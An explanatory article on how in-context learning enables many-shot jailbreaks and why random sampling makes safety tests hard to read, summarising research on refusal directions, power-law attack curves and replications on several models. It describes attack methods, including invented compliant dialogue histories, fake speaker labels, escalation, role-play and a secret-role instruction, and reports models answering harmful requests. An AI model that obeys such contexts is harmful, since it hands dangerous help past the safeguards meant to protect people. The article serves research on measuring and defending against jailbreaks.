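# In-Context Learning as a Route to Jailbreaks, and Why Random Outputs Make Safety Tests Hard to Read

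## How does a chat model adapt to a conversation, and where does chance come in?

A chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that writes replies by predicting, one small piece of text at a time, how a conversation continues. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse.

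A chat model adapts to whatever the current conversation contains. It picks up a format, a tone or a task from a few examples, which makes it useful, but it can pick up a habit of answering harmful questions in the same way, and many jailbreaks rely on this. The model also chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and answer the same request the next time. A tester who sees one refusal therefore can't conclude that the model will always refuse.

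### What the model reads

Language models process text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token for its Claude models at about 3.5 English characters. Before each reply, the model reads its context, which is all the text available to it: the conversation so far, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), any documents the user has attached, and the results of tools such as web search.

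The context window is the largest amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can read at once. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented OpenAI's GPT-3, which had a window of 2,048 tokens, or a few pages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's current flagship has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, about 500 times as many. Up to 922,000 of those can be input, which is enough for several novels or a very large number of examples.

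None of this text changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and determine how the model turns input into output. The weights stay fixed while people use the model, but the input changes from one reply to the next. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that each turn's input consists of all the earlier turns plus the user's new message, and that the model's reply then becomes part of the next turn's input. The model therefore receives its own earlier replies as text, like the rest of the conversation, and if its third reply went further than it should have, that reply helps to shape the fourth.

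When a conversation outgrows the context window, some chat interfaces drop the oldest text and some services replace it with a summary, so the model may no longer see exactly what a user wrote earlier. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), a test feature introduced in November keeps the conversation on the company's servers, so the user's software sends only the new messages with each later request. This changes where the text is stored between turns, but the model still works from the conversation.

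### Learning without any change to the weights

If a context contains the lines "sea: mer", "bread: pain" and "house: maison", followed by "cheese:", a capable model will very probably continue with "fromage". It follows the pattern in the three pairs, even without an instruction to translate into French. In a new conversation that starts with "cheese:" alone, the same model might offer a definition or a recipe, because the earlier pairs did not change its weights.

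In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by patterns in its context, with no change to its weights. Each example in the context is called a shot. Brown and colleagues measured the effect by giving GPT-3 no examples, one example, or as many as fit in its context window, typically 10 to 100. When the task was to remove stray symbols from a word, accuracy rose with the number of examples, and it rose more steeply for larger models. The pattern held for most of the tasks they studied, which suggests that the ability grows with general capability and would be hard to train away without making the model less useful.

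How can a model with fixed weights behave as if it had learned something? Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, call the mechanisms "still largely unknown", but they offer a piece of the answer that takes only a little algebra. The models in question consist of stacked blocks. In each block an attention layer mixes information from the context into the representation of the current token, and a further layer with fixed weights W processes the result. Write *a* for what attention delivers without the examples and *a′* for what it delivers with them. There is then a change ΔW for which

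(W + ΔW)*a* = W*a′*

So a model with the examples in its context gives the same output as a model that never saw them but has slightly different weights. The weight update only describes the result, since no computer performs it, and the ΔW that makes the equation true differs from one token to the next. The experiments that accompany the proof also use simple mathematical functions, which are very different from conversation. Still, the equation helps explain how a few hundred lines of text can act somewhat like a little extra training.

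Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe the same thing from the outside, in terms of evidence. A model has learned many patterns of behaviour, and each has some starting probability. The context then counts as evidence for one pattern or another, by Bayes' rule:

log(odds after the context) = log(odds before) + log(how much better the context fits this pattern than its alternative)

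In an invented example, a behaviour starts with a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Context that is twenty times as likely with the behaviour as without it raises the odds to 20 to 99, or about 17%. A second stretch of equally strong evidence raises them to 400 to 99, or about 80%. Two equal amounts of evidence have taken the behaviour from rare to occasional to normal. Real models discount examples as they accumulate, so the probability climbs more slowly, but it still follows an S-shaped curve.

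Bigelow and colleagues tested the account mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta whose weights anyone can download. They asked it whether it would say certain statements, many of them typical of a narcissist or a nihilist, and put up to 128 example answers in the context. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities on data not used for fitting. Yes-or-no questions to a small model are an easy test, and the formula may not work as well for full answers to dangerous questions. The idea of starting odds still applies there, because safety training acts on those odds.

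### Refusal as a matter of probability

Developers first pretrain a model on a huge collection of text, which teaches it to predict the next token. The pretrained model is good at continuing documents of all kinds but not especially good at answering questions. Further training turns it into an assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank replies to the same message, and the training makes replies like the higher-ranked ones more likely.

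The training format also matters. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, point out that special markers label text as coming from the system prompt, the user or the assistant. In training, the text marked as the assistant's usually shows good behavior, which for a harmful request means refusing. This training makes refusals more likely and answers to harmful requests less likely, but it has no step that finds and deletes dangerous knowledge in the weights.

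The best evidence that the ability survives comes from models' activations, the numbers they compute while processing text. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) identifies one direction in these activations, the refusal direction, whose strength tracks and partly controls whether a model refuses. When researchers removed it, chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests began to give unsafe answers, and when they added it, the models refused harmless requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later identified distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, though steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between too little refusal and too much. Zhao and colleagues (2025), whose findings *Minionese* (2026) summarises, also separated a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal, so a model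 may still represent a request as harmful while a jailbreak suppresses the refusal.

Training cannot have deleted an ability that returns when someone removes one direction from the model's activations. Ordinary users of a chat product cannot edit the activations directly, but they can add to the context. In Bigelow and colleagues' account, intervening on the activations shifts the starting odds of a behaviour, while the context supplies evidence for or against it. Either can bring back a behaviour that training had made rare.

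### How the next token gets chosen

A model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. As a teaching page from the University of New Mexico explains, the model then samples from that distribution, drawing one token at random, with more likely tokens drawn more often. The model adds the new token to the context and repeats the process.

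The formula contains a setting called temperature, which controls how far the choice departs from the most probable token:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, T is the temperature and p_i is the token's probability. The sum in the denominator runs over all tokens and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing by a small T widens the gaps between scores, so the model almost always picks the highest-scoring token, while a large T narrows the gaps and makes lower-scoring tokens more likely.

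In a simplified case, the vocabulary has only two tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. Given a harmful request, the model gives the refusal token a score of 4 and the answer token a score of 0. At temperature T = 1, the answer token has a probability of 1 / (e⁴ + 1), or 1.8%, which is roughly one draw in 56. At T = 0.5, the gap of 4 between the scores counts as a gap of 8, and the probability falls to 0.03%, or roughly one draw in 3,000, even though the model's scores have not changed.

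The context changes the scores themselves. In the next table, the refusal token's score stays at 4 while the answer token's score rises, as it might when the context fills with evidence for answering.

| Score of the refusal token | Score of the answer token | Probability of the answer token at T = 1 | Probability of the answer token at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 2 | 11.9% | 1.8% |
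| 4 | 3 | 26.9% | 11.9% |
| 4 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 5 | 73.1% | 88.1% |

No entry is zero, because the exponential function is positive for every finite score. With plain sampling, training can therefore make the answer token very unlikely but never impossible. As the bottom row shows, a low temperature protects the model only while refusal is more likely than the answer. Once the context reverses that order, a low temperature makes the unsafe choice even more likely.

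Many users can no longer adjust the temperature setting. Anthropic's *Migration guide* warns that Claude Opus 5 returns an error for any temperature other than the default, and according to the programming site Real Python, Anthropic's newer models accept only 1.0. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to omit the setting whenever a model reasons before it replies, and GPT-6 Astra always does. Outside testers therefore can't lower the temperature to make these models' outputs less random. Even where a temperature of zero is available, identical inputs can produce different outputs.

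### Why the opening matters so much

One unlucky token often affects the rest of a reply, because each token becomes part of the context for those that follow, and a reply tends to go on as it began. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that even a pretrained model with no safety training is likely to continue safely if its output starts with the first words of a refusal. The paper also compares safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with versions that had no safety training. The probabilities they gave each token differed far more over the first few tokens of a reply than later on, so safety training had mostly changed how these models began their replies. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) treats those first tokens as a signal that sets the state for everything after them.

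*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers one explanation for why refusal training mostly affects the opening of a reply. Developers train the model on whole refusals, but once a refusal has begun, its remaining words are easy to predict from the words already there, so training has little to correct in them. Training therefore has much less effect on how the model continues a reply that has gotten past the opening without refusing.

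In the two-token example, then, the 1.8% is close to the chance that the entire reply goes wrong. Real replies are more complicated, because a refusal can open in many ways and a reply that starts out helpful can still break off. Reasoning models also write out their reasoning before the visible reply. That reasoning is drawn token by token too, and it may determine whether the model refuses before the user sees the first word.

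### The terms for measuring it

A tester wants to know a request's single-attempt success probability, *p*, which is the chance that one attempt with that request produces an unsafe answer. This includes all unsafe answers, whatever their opening token. A tester can't determine *p* from a single reply, because each reply is either safe or unsafe.

Published tests usually report an attack success rate (ASR) instead, which is the share of test requests for which an attack is judged to have produced an unsafe answer. ASR is easy to confuse with *p*, but the same ASR can result from very different values of *p*. If a test sends 100 requests once each and 20 lead to unsafe answers, the ASR is 20%. It could be that 20 of the requests succeed every time and the other 80 never do, or that each of the 100 has a *p* of 20%. The ASR would be about 20% in both cases, but in the second the model wouldn't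 reliably refuse any of the requests.

A person, a fixed rule or another model also has to judge which replies are unsafe. Ackerman and Panickssery, for example, showed each reply to two large models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, and had each label it "appropriate" or "not appropriate". A different judge, or a differently worded question to the same judge, can change the ASR even when the model under test stays the same.

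An attacker who cannot change the model's weights or temperature can still choose the context, mainly in three ways. The attacker can supply examples, as in many-shot jailbreaking, by filling the context with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, so that complying becomes the pattern to continue. The attacker can escalate, starting with something harmless and moving towards the real request over several turns that each build on the model's own replies. Or the attacker can use role-play, assigning the model the persona of a character who would not refuse, whose behaviour the model then produces.

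## Can examples in the context override safety training?

Examples in the context can override safety training. Models that refuse a harmful question when it is asked alone have answered it after reading enough invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. The most detailed evidence is from 2024 and covers models that developers have since replaced. Comparable public tests of today's strongest models are hard to find.

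### From a handful of examples to hundreds

The idea of using examples to override safety training is older than long context windows. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, credit Rao and colleagues with proposing it in 2023 and Wei and colleagues with studying it the same year. An attacker put a few exchanges before a request, each showing an assistant doing what the real model would refuse. According to *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025), Wei's group showed that a model could imitate unsafe behaviour by completing the pattern, without being told to break its rules. Wang and colleagues then found that success rose with the number and quality of the examples.

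Those early attacks typically used 8 to 16 examples, and there wasn't room for many more. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a plain-language account of the work by Anil and colleagues, reports that the typical context window at the start of 2023 held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. A year later some windows were hundreds of times larger. The Anthropic team tested what would happen if an attacker filled that space, and briefed other developers on the results before publishing.

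In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker sends the model a single input containing the invented exchanges followed by the real question. Anil and colleagues used an internal model without safety training to write the exchanges, then shuffled their order.

### What the attack did to Claude 2.0

Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. The hardest test used harmful requests in four categories, written by a model to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Claude 2.0 also labelled each reply as a refusal or as potentially harmful, after seeing about a dozen labelled examples. Its labels agreed with human labels on about 98% of 2,000 test cases.

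The table gives the share of replies that the judge labelled harmful.

| Examples in the context | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
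| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The percentages are all multiples of 1/256, so each entry is apparently based on 256 replies, and each reply changes it by 0.4 percentage points. The judge makes mistakes on about 2% of cases, so the top rows are indistinguishable from zero. The numbers further down are far too large for judging errors to explain.

Anil and colleagues report that the attack doesn't work at all with 5 examples and works consistently with 256. Their data support the first claim well for harmful requests, but "consistently" is too strong. With 205 examples, the most in the table, Claude 2.0 still gave a safe reply to 27% of the deceptive requests and 61% of the violent or hateful ones. The researchers saw no plateau in the attack's effectiveness up to their longest inputs, which were nearly 70,000 tokens, although success on discriminatory requests rose only three points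 over the last step, so that curve may have begun to flatten. GPT-6 Astra accepts inputs up to about thirteen times as long as the longest they tested.

Another test used 568 harmless questions, such as ones about Cantonese opera or buying a guitar, and counted how often Claude 2.0 replied with an insult. About 8 examples were enough to get insults more than half the time, and 256 pushed the rate above 90%. Deceptive requests took about 128 examples to reach 50%, and violent ones were still below that at 205. If the evidence account of Bigelow and colleagues is right, we should expect these differences, because each behaviour has its own starting probability.

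The remaining test used yes/no questions that probe for traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. It compared five models: Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and Mistral 7B from the French company Mistral. Around 128 examples were enough to make all five give the malevolent answer almost every time, so the weakness wasn't limited to one developer's training. However, a one-word answer about personality gives nobody dangerous information, and the paper reports success rates for the harmful requests themselves only for Claude 2.0.

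A separate part of the team repeated the attack with its own code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, this time with GPT-4 as the judge. With 128 examples, Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of 200 requests. The best competing attack in HarmBench's published results had reached 2% against the same model. This replication is reassuring as a check on the code, but one by an outside group would be stronger confirmation.

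### The law behind the curve

Success rates are a poor instrument when an attack rarely works. A test with 256 replies will usually show zero successes whether the true chance is one in ten thousand or one in a million, so it can't reveal that an attack has become a hundred times more likely to succeed. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that a model assigned to particular harmful answers. Across their tests, it followed a formula:

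−E[log P] = C·n^(−α) + K

The number of examples is n, and P is the probability of the harmful answer after the model has read them. The natural logarithm of P is negative because P is less than 1, so the minus sign makes the result positive. A smaller value means the harmful answer is more likely, and zero would mean it is certain. E is the average over many questions and many draws of examples.

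The other three symbols are constants, which the researchers fitted to the data:

- C says how unlikely the harmful answer is at the outset. With K at zero, C is exactly the value of −log P after one example.
- α, the exponent, says how quickly additional examples wear that resistance down.
- K is the part that no number of examples removes. The formula never lets P rise above e^(−K), so a K of 0.69 would cap it at about 50%.

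For an invented yes/no question with C = 10, α = 0.5 and K = 0, −log P is 10 after one example, so P is e^(−10), or about 0.005%. After 16 examples, −log P is 10 divided by the square root of 16, or 2.5, and P rises to 8%. The next table continues the calculation and repeats it once with C doubled and once with α halved.

| Examples (n) | C = 10, α = 0.5 | C = 20, α = 0.5 | C = 10, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
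| 1 | 0.005% | 0.0000002% | 0.005% |
| 16 | 8% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 64 | 29% | 8% | 3% |
| 256 | 54% | 29% | 8% |
| 1,024 | 73% | 54% | 17% |

Doubling C makes the harmful answer about 22,000 times less likely at one example, but an attacker can still raise its probability to 54% by using 1,024 examples instead of 256. Halving α has no effect at one example, but it raises the number of examples needed to reach 54% from 256 to 65,536. When K is zero, the formula is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes. Changing C moves the whole line up or down, which is why researchers speak of the intercept, and changing α changes the slope.

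A developer who tests only short prompts will therefore measure the intercept but not the slope. This matters because ordinary safety training, in the same paper, mainly raised the intercept and left the slope roughly unchanged.

The formula is harder to interpret outside the yes/no case. For a long harmful answer, P is the probability of that exact text, and −log P runs into the hundreds. This number can't be converted into the chance of a jailbreak, since the model could comply in countless other words, but it does show the direction and speed of change. The formula also breaks down at n = 0, where n^(−α) is infinite. An appendix to the paper gives a variant, C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, that stays finite with no examples and fits better when there are few. The researchers concede that the better fit may come simply from having an extra constant, n_c, to adjust.

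### Topic, format and model size

An attacker who wants dangerous information usually doesn't have it, so they can't write correct examples about it. Anil and colleagues tested how much protection this gives by asking Claude 2.0 questions from the deception category with examples drawn from other categories. Examples about discrimination alone didn't work, but a mix of examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. For most other categories, leaving out examples from the question's own category weakened the attack, but its success rate still rose as more examples were added.

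On the evidence account from the previous section, this may be because a long run of discriminatory answers fits an assistant with one bad habit, while a mixture of bad answers fits an assistant that will answer anything. The experiment measured success rates, so it can't confirm that the model generalised this way. Either way, withholding dangerous facts from attackers doesn't stop them from building examples out of other material.

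A filter could look for the labels that mark who is speaking in the standard attack, but the attack also works with other labels. When Anil and colleagues changed the labels in several ways and tested the result on the insult questions, the intercept moved but the slope hardly did. If anything, the altered versions were more effective, possibly because safety training had never covered such formats. Over the first few exchanges, Claude 2.0's internal representation of an unfamiliar label drew closer to that of the real label it replaced, which suggests that the model was learning the format from the context along with the behaviour.

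Ackerman and Panickssery got a different result with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When they replaced the usual labels with made-up ones, even their longest attacks produced almost no unsafe answers to harmful requests. The model still produced insults, at a rate of 73% according to one judge and 54% according to the other. The researchers suspect that such a small model partly fails to understand the new labels. If they're right, its resistance comes from its limited ability, and a more capable model would not have it.

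Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from the examples, with higher values of α, and needed fewer of them to reach a given probability of a harmful answer. Anil and colleagues warn that the attack may get more effective as models grow. In an appendix, they also report results for an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). A single α fitted all sizes on a test of truthfulness and a test of school mathematics. On those two tests, size changed only the constant that takes the place of K, but this simpler rule failed on the psychopathy questions. Larger models were often easier to influence, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule about how α depends on size.

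### The same curve on harmless tasks

Anil and colleagues also gave examples of ordinary tasks to the pretrained model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0. The examples came from six public question sets on logic, trivia, common sense and truthfulness. The probability of the expected answers rose with the number of examples, following the same kind of power law.

Anthropic suggests that many-shot jailbreaking can count as a special case of in-context learning, applied to a bad pattern. The technical paper reports only "some evidence" for a shared mechanism. This wording is safer because many different processes produce power laws, so a matching curve can't identify the cause.

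The paper uses a simplified model to show that such curves can arise naturally. In this model, one component averages the information from all n examples and passes the average on. With few examples, the average depends heavily on which ones are in the context. As n grows, the average stabilizes, and the gap between the expected success rate and its final value shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. The researchers left it to future work to test whether real models operate this way, and *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) still criticizes earlier studies for establishing the vulnerability without explaining why the examples compel a model to comply.

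If the mechanism is shared, developers can't stop the attack by suppressing in-context learning without also losing much of what makes the model useful.

### An invented history is not a conversation

The basic attack requires an interface that accepts an invented conversation history, such as the programming interfaces (APIs) that developers use to build products. Anil and colleagues point out that ChatGPT and Claude.ai gave users no way to insert a fake dialogue into a conversation's history. The success rates above therefore don't describe what an ordinary user of a chat website could achieve.

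In a real session, the model writes the assistant's replies. Someone who asks Claude a hundred harmful questions in a row will mostly get refusals, and each refusal stays in the context as evidence for refusing the next question. To get a hundred compliant answers from the model, the user would already need a working jailbreak. An attacker can instead invent the history and write the compliant answers, so the model only has to continue the pattern.

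The model can treat the attacker's invented replies as its own because they carry the marker that labelled the assistant's text in training. If a host strips out the official labels, the attacker can still write a dialogue with imitation labels inside an ordinary user message, though the model may or may not treat it as a record of what the assistant does.

A many-shot test shows how a model behaves when someone else controls the entire context. That matters for companies that sell API access, and it may come to matter elsewhere. Anil and colleagues mention that an attacker could plant harmful material in a legitimate-looking document, such as a textbook, which a user then gives to a model without checking, but they didn't test this.

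### How newer models respond

Ackerman and Panickssery repeated the attack in 2025 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using three sets of harmful requests and one set of questions designed to elicit insults. They had the model pick its most probable token at every step, which largely removes chance from the replies. With no examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as the judge, rated between 1% and 5% of the replies inappropriate, depending on the set. With four examples, the rate changed little for harmful requests, at 3% to 6%, but rose to 42% for the insult questions. With the most examples tested (48 for most sets and 28 for one), the rate was 21% to 44% for harmful requests and 96% for the insult questions. The probability of harmful answers again followed a power law.

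This is useful confirmation on a newer model from a different company, with data that anyone can inspect. It isn't fully independent, since Panickssery was also an author of the 2024 paper. The test also couldn't include hundreds of examples, because they wouldn't fit in the model's context window, which the researchers give as 8,192 tokens.

*PANDAS* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2025) used more examples, up to 128 on the models that could take that many. The paper mainly proposes a stronger attack, but it reports results for the plain many-shot version as a baseline. The table shows three of its five models on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for unsafe text, judged the responses. A request counted as a success if any of three attempts worked, so these figures are somewhat higher than single attempts would give.

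| Model | No examples | 8 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.6% | 3.1% | 31.9% | 45.0% | 41.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.4% | 3.1% | 8.9% | 10.6% | 11.0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 1.4% | 34.2% | 32.1% | 36.2% | 32.9% |

The attack's effectiveness varied across three models of about the same size. It worked on GLM-4-9B after 8 examples, and adding more made little difference. It failed on most requests to Qwen-2.5-7B, regardless of the number of examples. On Llama-3.1-8B, the results were much as the 2024 results would predict up to 64 examples, after which the attack became slightly less effective.

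The drop for Llama is only 16 requests out of 520, but the same model also fell from 43% to 40% on HarmBench, which makes the drop harder to dismiss as noise. The formula is compatible with a levelling-off if K is large enough, but not with a decline, because C·n^(−α) can only shrink as n grows. However, the formula describes the probability of given answers, not the success rate, so the two findings don't strictly contradict each other.

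Ma and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Models with around 8 billion parameters may accept long inputs without making good use of everything in them. Developers may also have trained the newer models against this attack, which they had known about since 2024, and that training could work best at the number of examples it included. Meta did give Llama 3.1 safety training aimed at long contexts. No one has tested either explanation directly in these models.

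Either way, the results weaken the most pessimistic reading of the 2024 paper. Anil and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Wolf and colleagues (2023) that a long enough prompt can elicit any behaviour a model is capable of, if the model updates on its context by Bayes' rule. Real models do this only approximately, and an attacker who keeps adding examples of the same kind is not guaranteed to elicit the behaviour.

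A search in October 2026 found no many-shot results for the current frontier models, either in system cards (the safety reports that developers publish with new models) or in independent tests. Developers may well run such tests without publishing them, or publish them under another name. Researchers still treat the attack as a problem, as the defence paper from 2026 shows. The security company Adversa AI reports that a different attack built on a few examples succeeded 60% of the time against GPT-5.4 and never against the older GPT-5, but these are a vendor's own figures.

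Broader tests suggest that one number per model wouldn't answer the question, because a model's resistance can vary by topic. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an alarming gap between the most and least resistant frontier models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker says that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for requests about biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. The speaker attributes the difference to companies investing specifically in protecting a narrow set of topics. A many-shot test on biological questions could therefore make a model look far safer than the same test on fraud or harassment.

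## Does the model learn from the examples, or does length alone weaken it?

Models learn from the examples. In the best-controlled test so far, harmful examples made most models more willing to answer harmful requests, while harmless examples usually had no effect or made them less willing. Length may also weaken safety in some models when the prompt nearly fills the context window, but most of the evidence for this comes from tests that also told the model to drop its restrictions.

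If harmful examples are what weaken a model's refusals, developers can build a filter to look for them. But if any long text has this effect, there is nothing for a filter to detect, and someone in a long, innocent conversation is using a less safe model without knowing it.

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why prompts full of examples can weaken refusals. The first, belief updating, is that the examples are evidence about what kind of character is answering. The second, implicit optimisation, is that the examples act on the model like a small amount of extra training. Both could be true, since the first describes the model's behaviour and the second its internal workings. The third explanation, which competes with both, is that a long context weakens refusals whatever it contains.

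### Examples as evidence

For a model whose activations nobody has altered, the formula from Bigelow and colleagues depends on the number of examples as follows:

log(odds of the behaviour) = b + γN^(1−α)

Here N is the number of examples, b is the logarithm of the starting odds, and γ is the strength of the evidence. Suppose the examples show an assistant giving a narcissist's answers. Each one fits a narcissist perfectly and counts as one point of evidence against the ordinary assistant. A model that gave every example full weight would add the same amount to the log-odds each time. Real models discount later examples, so the formula raises N to a power below 1. A larger α means later examples count for less.

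In a hypothetical example where b is −9.2 (odds of about 1 in 10,000), γ is 1 and α is 0.5, the log-odds are −9.2 + √N.

| Examples (N) | Log-odds | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9.2 | 0.01% |
| 16 | −5.2 | 0.55% |
| 64 | −1.2 | 23% |
| 100 | 0.8 | 69% |
| 144 | 2.8 | 94% |

The first 16 examples and the next 48 each add 4 to the log-odds, but only the second increase would be easy to notice in the model's behaviour.

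The behaviour becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero, which here happens at about 85 examples. With higher starting odds it would happen sooner, at about 52 examples if b were −7.2.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this by steering the model, which means adding a chosen direction to its activations. In their account, steering shifts the starting odds. They combined 29 steering strengths with 25 different example counts and fitted the formula's four constants to the results. In Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions for the tipping point correlated at 0.97 with the measured ones. This is better evidence than a good fit to a single curve, because the formula connects two different ways of changing the model.

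The correlation of 0.98 between predicted and actual probabilities is weaker evidence for the formula than it seems. The test data came from steering strengths left out of the fitting, so the formula was mostly interpolating between curves that had already been fitted. Many of the probabilities were also close to 1, where any S-shaped curve would fit well. For traits that the model was already likely to show, such as an interest in science, the correlation fell to 0.87. The fit also describes averages over 100 randomly drawn contexts, so a single conversation could differ from it.

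The yes/no persona questions gave similar results in two other small models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters. A revision from March 2026 adds Llama-3.1-70B, which adopted the personas after a few examples, and the formula fit its results with the same correlation of 0.98. The revision also adds a task in which the examples swapped the meanings of three answers, "positive", "neutral" and "negative". The formula fit those results with a correlation of 0.96, though the model needed many more examples. None of these tests covered full answers to dangerous questions.

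### Examples as a dose of training

The equation from Dherin and colleagues shows that a context can have the same effect as a change in the weights, but it doesn't specify what kind of change. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* proposes that harmful examples in the context have roughly the same effect as training on them would.

When developers fine-tune a model, they calculate for each example which small change in the weights would make the desired answer more likely, and then move the weights in that direction. The paper applies the same calculation to the examples in a context. Let Z be the model's internal representation of the final harmful request, and let L_i measure how unlikely the model finds the harmful answer in example i. The predicted shift in Z is

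ΔZ ≈ −(η/N) Σ_i ∇Z · ∇L_i

The symbol ∇ stands for how a quantity changes as the weights change, and η is the size of the training step. Each example shifts the representation of the request in the same direction as real training on that example would.

The paper calls this a proof, which is too strong, because the derivation assumes that the context acts like a training step and works out what would follow. The formula also divides by N, which turns the sum into an average. If the examples resemble one another, a hundred of them should shift the request about as far as ten. The attack gets stronger with more examples only if η grows with N, and the paper gives no rule for that, so the formula may explain the direction of the shift but not why it accumulates.

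The paper's measurement is more useful than its argument. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (a model from the Chinese company Alibaba) the same harmful request, preceded by 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples. They recorded each model's activations at the last token and plotted them on two axes, chosen beforehand to capture the main differences between ordinary harmful and harmless requests. With one example, the activations fell among those for harmful requests. With more examples, they moved steadily toward those for harmless requests, and with 16 they lay entirely on the harmless side.

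A model may still refuse a request that falls on the harmless side of the plot. By the paper's figures, Qwen2.5-7B refused most harmful requests from the HarmBench collection even with 32 examples in the context. The paper gives the attack's success rate there as 22% in one part and 39.5% in another. The request in the plot could have been one that Qwen answered, but the two axes may also leave out part of what determines a refusal.

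The main text reports no comparison with harmless examples or meaningless text of the same length. Without one, the drift could come from the harmful content, the pattern of questions and answers, or the added text before the request.

### Filling the context with harmless text

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, made that kind of comparison, though they measured success rates instead of activations. They filled contexts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful examples, harmless examples, essays, or dummy text (mock Latin used as a placeholder). They then made one of 50 harmful requests, chosen because models refused them without any examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the replies. Harmless examples and dummy text often worked as well as harmful examples or better, and the researchers concluded that context length is "the primary factor" in the attack's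 success.

Their best evidence for this comes from keeping the length at 128,000 tokens while varying the number of examples, with 128 long harmful examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. Llama-3.1-70B gave unsafe answers to 88%, 85% and 80% of the requests, respectively. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rates were 92%, 87% and 64%. Using sixteen times as many examples changed the rates much less than the belief-updating formula would predict if every example counted equally.

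But the examples might not count equally. A harmful answer of a thousand tokens could well be stronger evidence than one of fifty, so the evidence may build up with the amount of harmful text. Separating the effect of length from the effect of evidence therefore requires harmless filler. The table shows what happened when different material filled the longest contexts.

| Material in the context | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
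|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 87% | 85% | 0% |
| Half harmful, half harmless examples | 50% | 68% | 0% |
| Harmless examples | 71% | 33% | 2% |
| Dummy text laid out as questions and answers | 10% | 76% | 4% |
| Essays | 68% | 15% | 0% |
| Dummy text as prose | 18% | 95% | 5% |

Length alone doesn't decide the outcome. These contexts are all about the same length, but the figures range from 10% to 87% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 15% to 95% for Llama-3.1-70B. The differences show no clear pattern, since essays worked on one model and mock Latin on the other. None of the six fillings worked on Llama-3.1-8B, and none produced a figure above 27% on the three remaining models.

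In nearly all of these experiments, the context also opened with an instruction to adopt a secret role without the usual restrictions, which is itself a jailbreak attempt. Kim and colleagues chose this instruction because it brought out the differences between contexts most clearly. Most of their results therefore show how filler affects a model that someone is already trying to jailbreak.

The examples had a clear effect even in short contexts. With the secret role and no examples, Llama-3.1-70B answered 3% of the requests. After one harmless example, a few hundred tokens of text, it answered 83%, and after eight it answered 90%. Length can't explain this, because the contexts were still short. Perhaps the role instruction had almost succeeded by itself, and one exchange with a cooperative assistant was enough to make the model comply. Longer contexts then mostly made the model safer. As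 more harmless examples were added, the rate fell to 57% at 16 and to zero at 256, before rising to 33% at 512.

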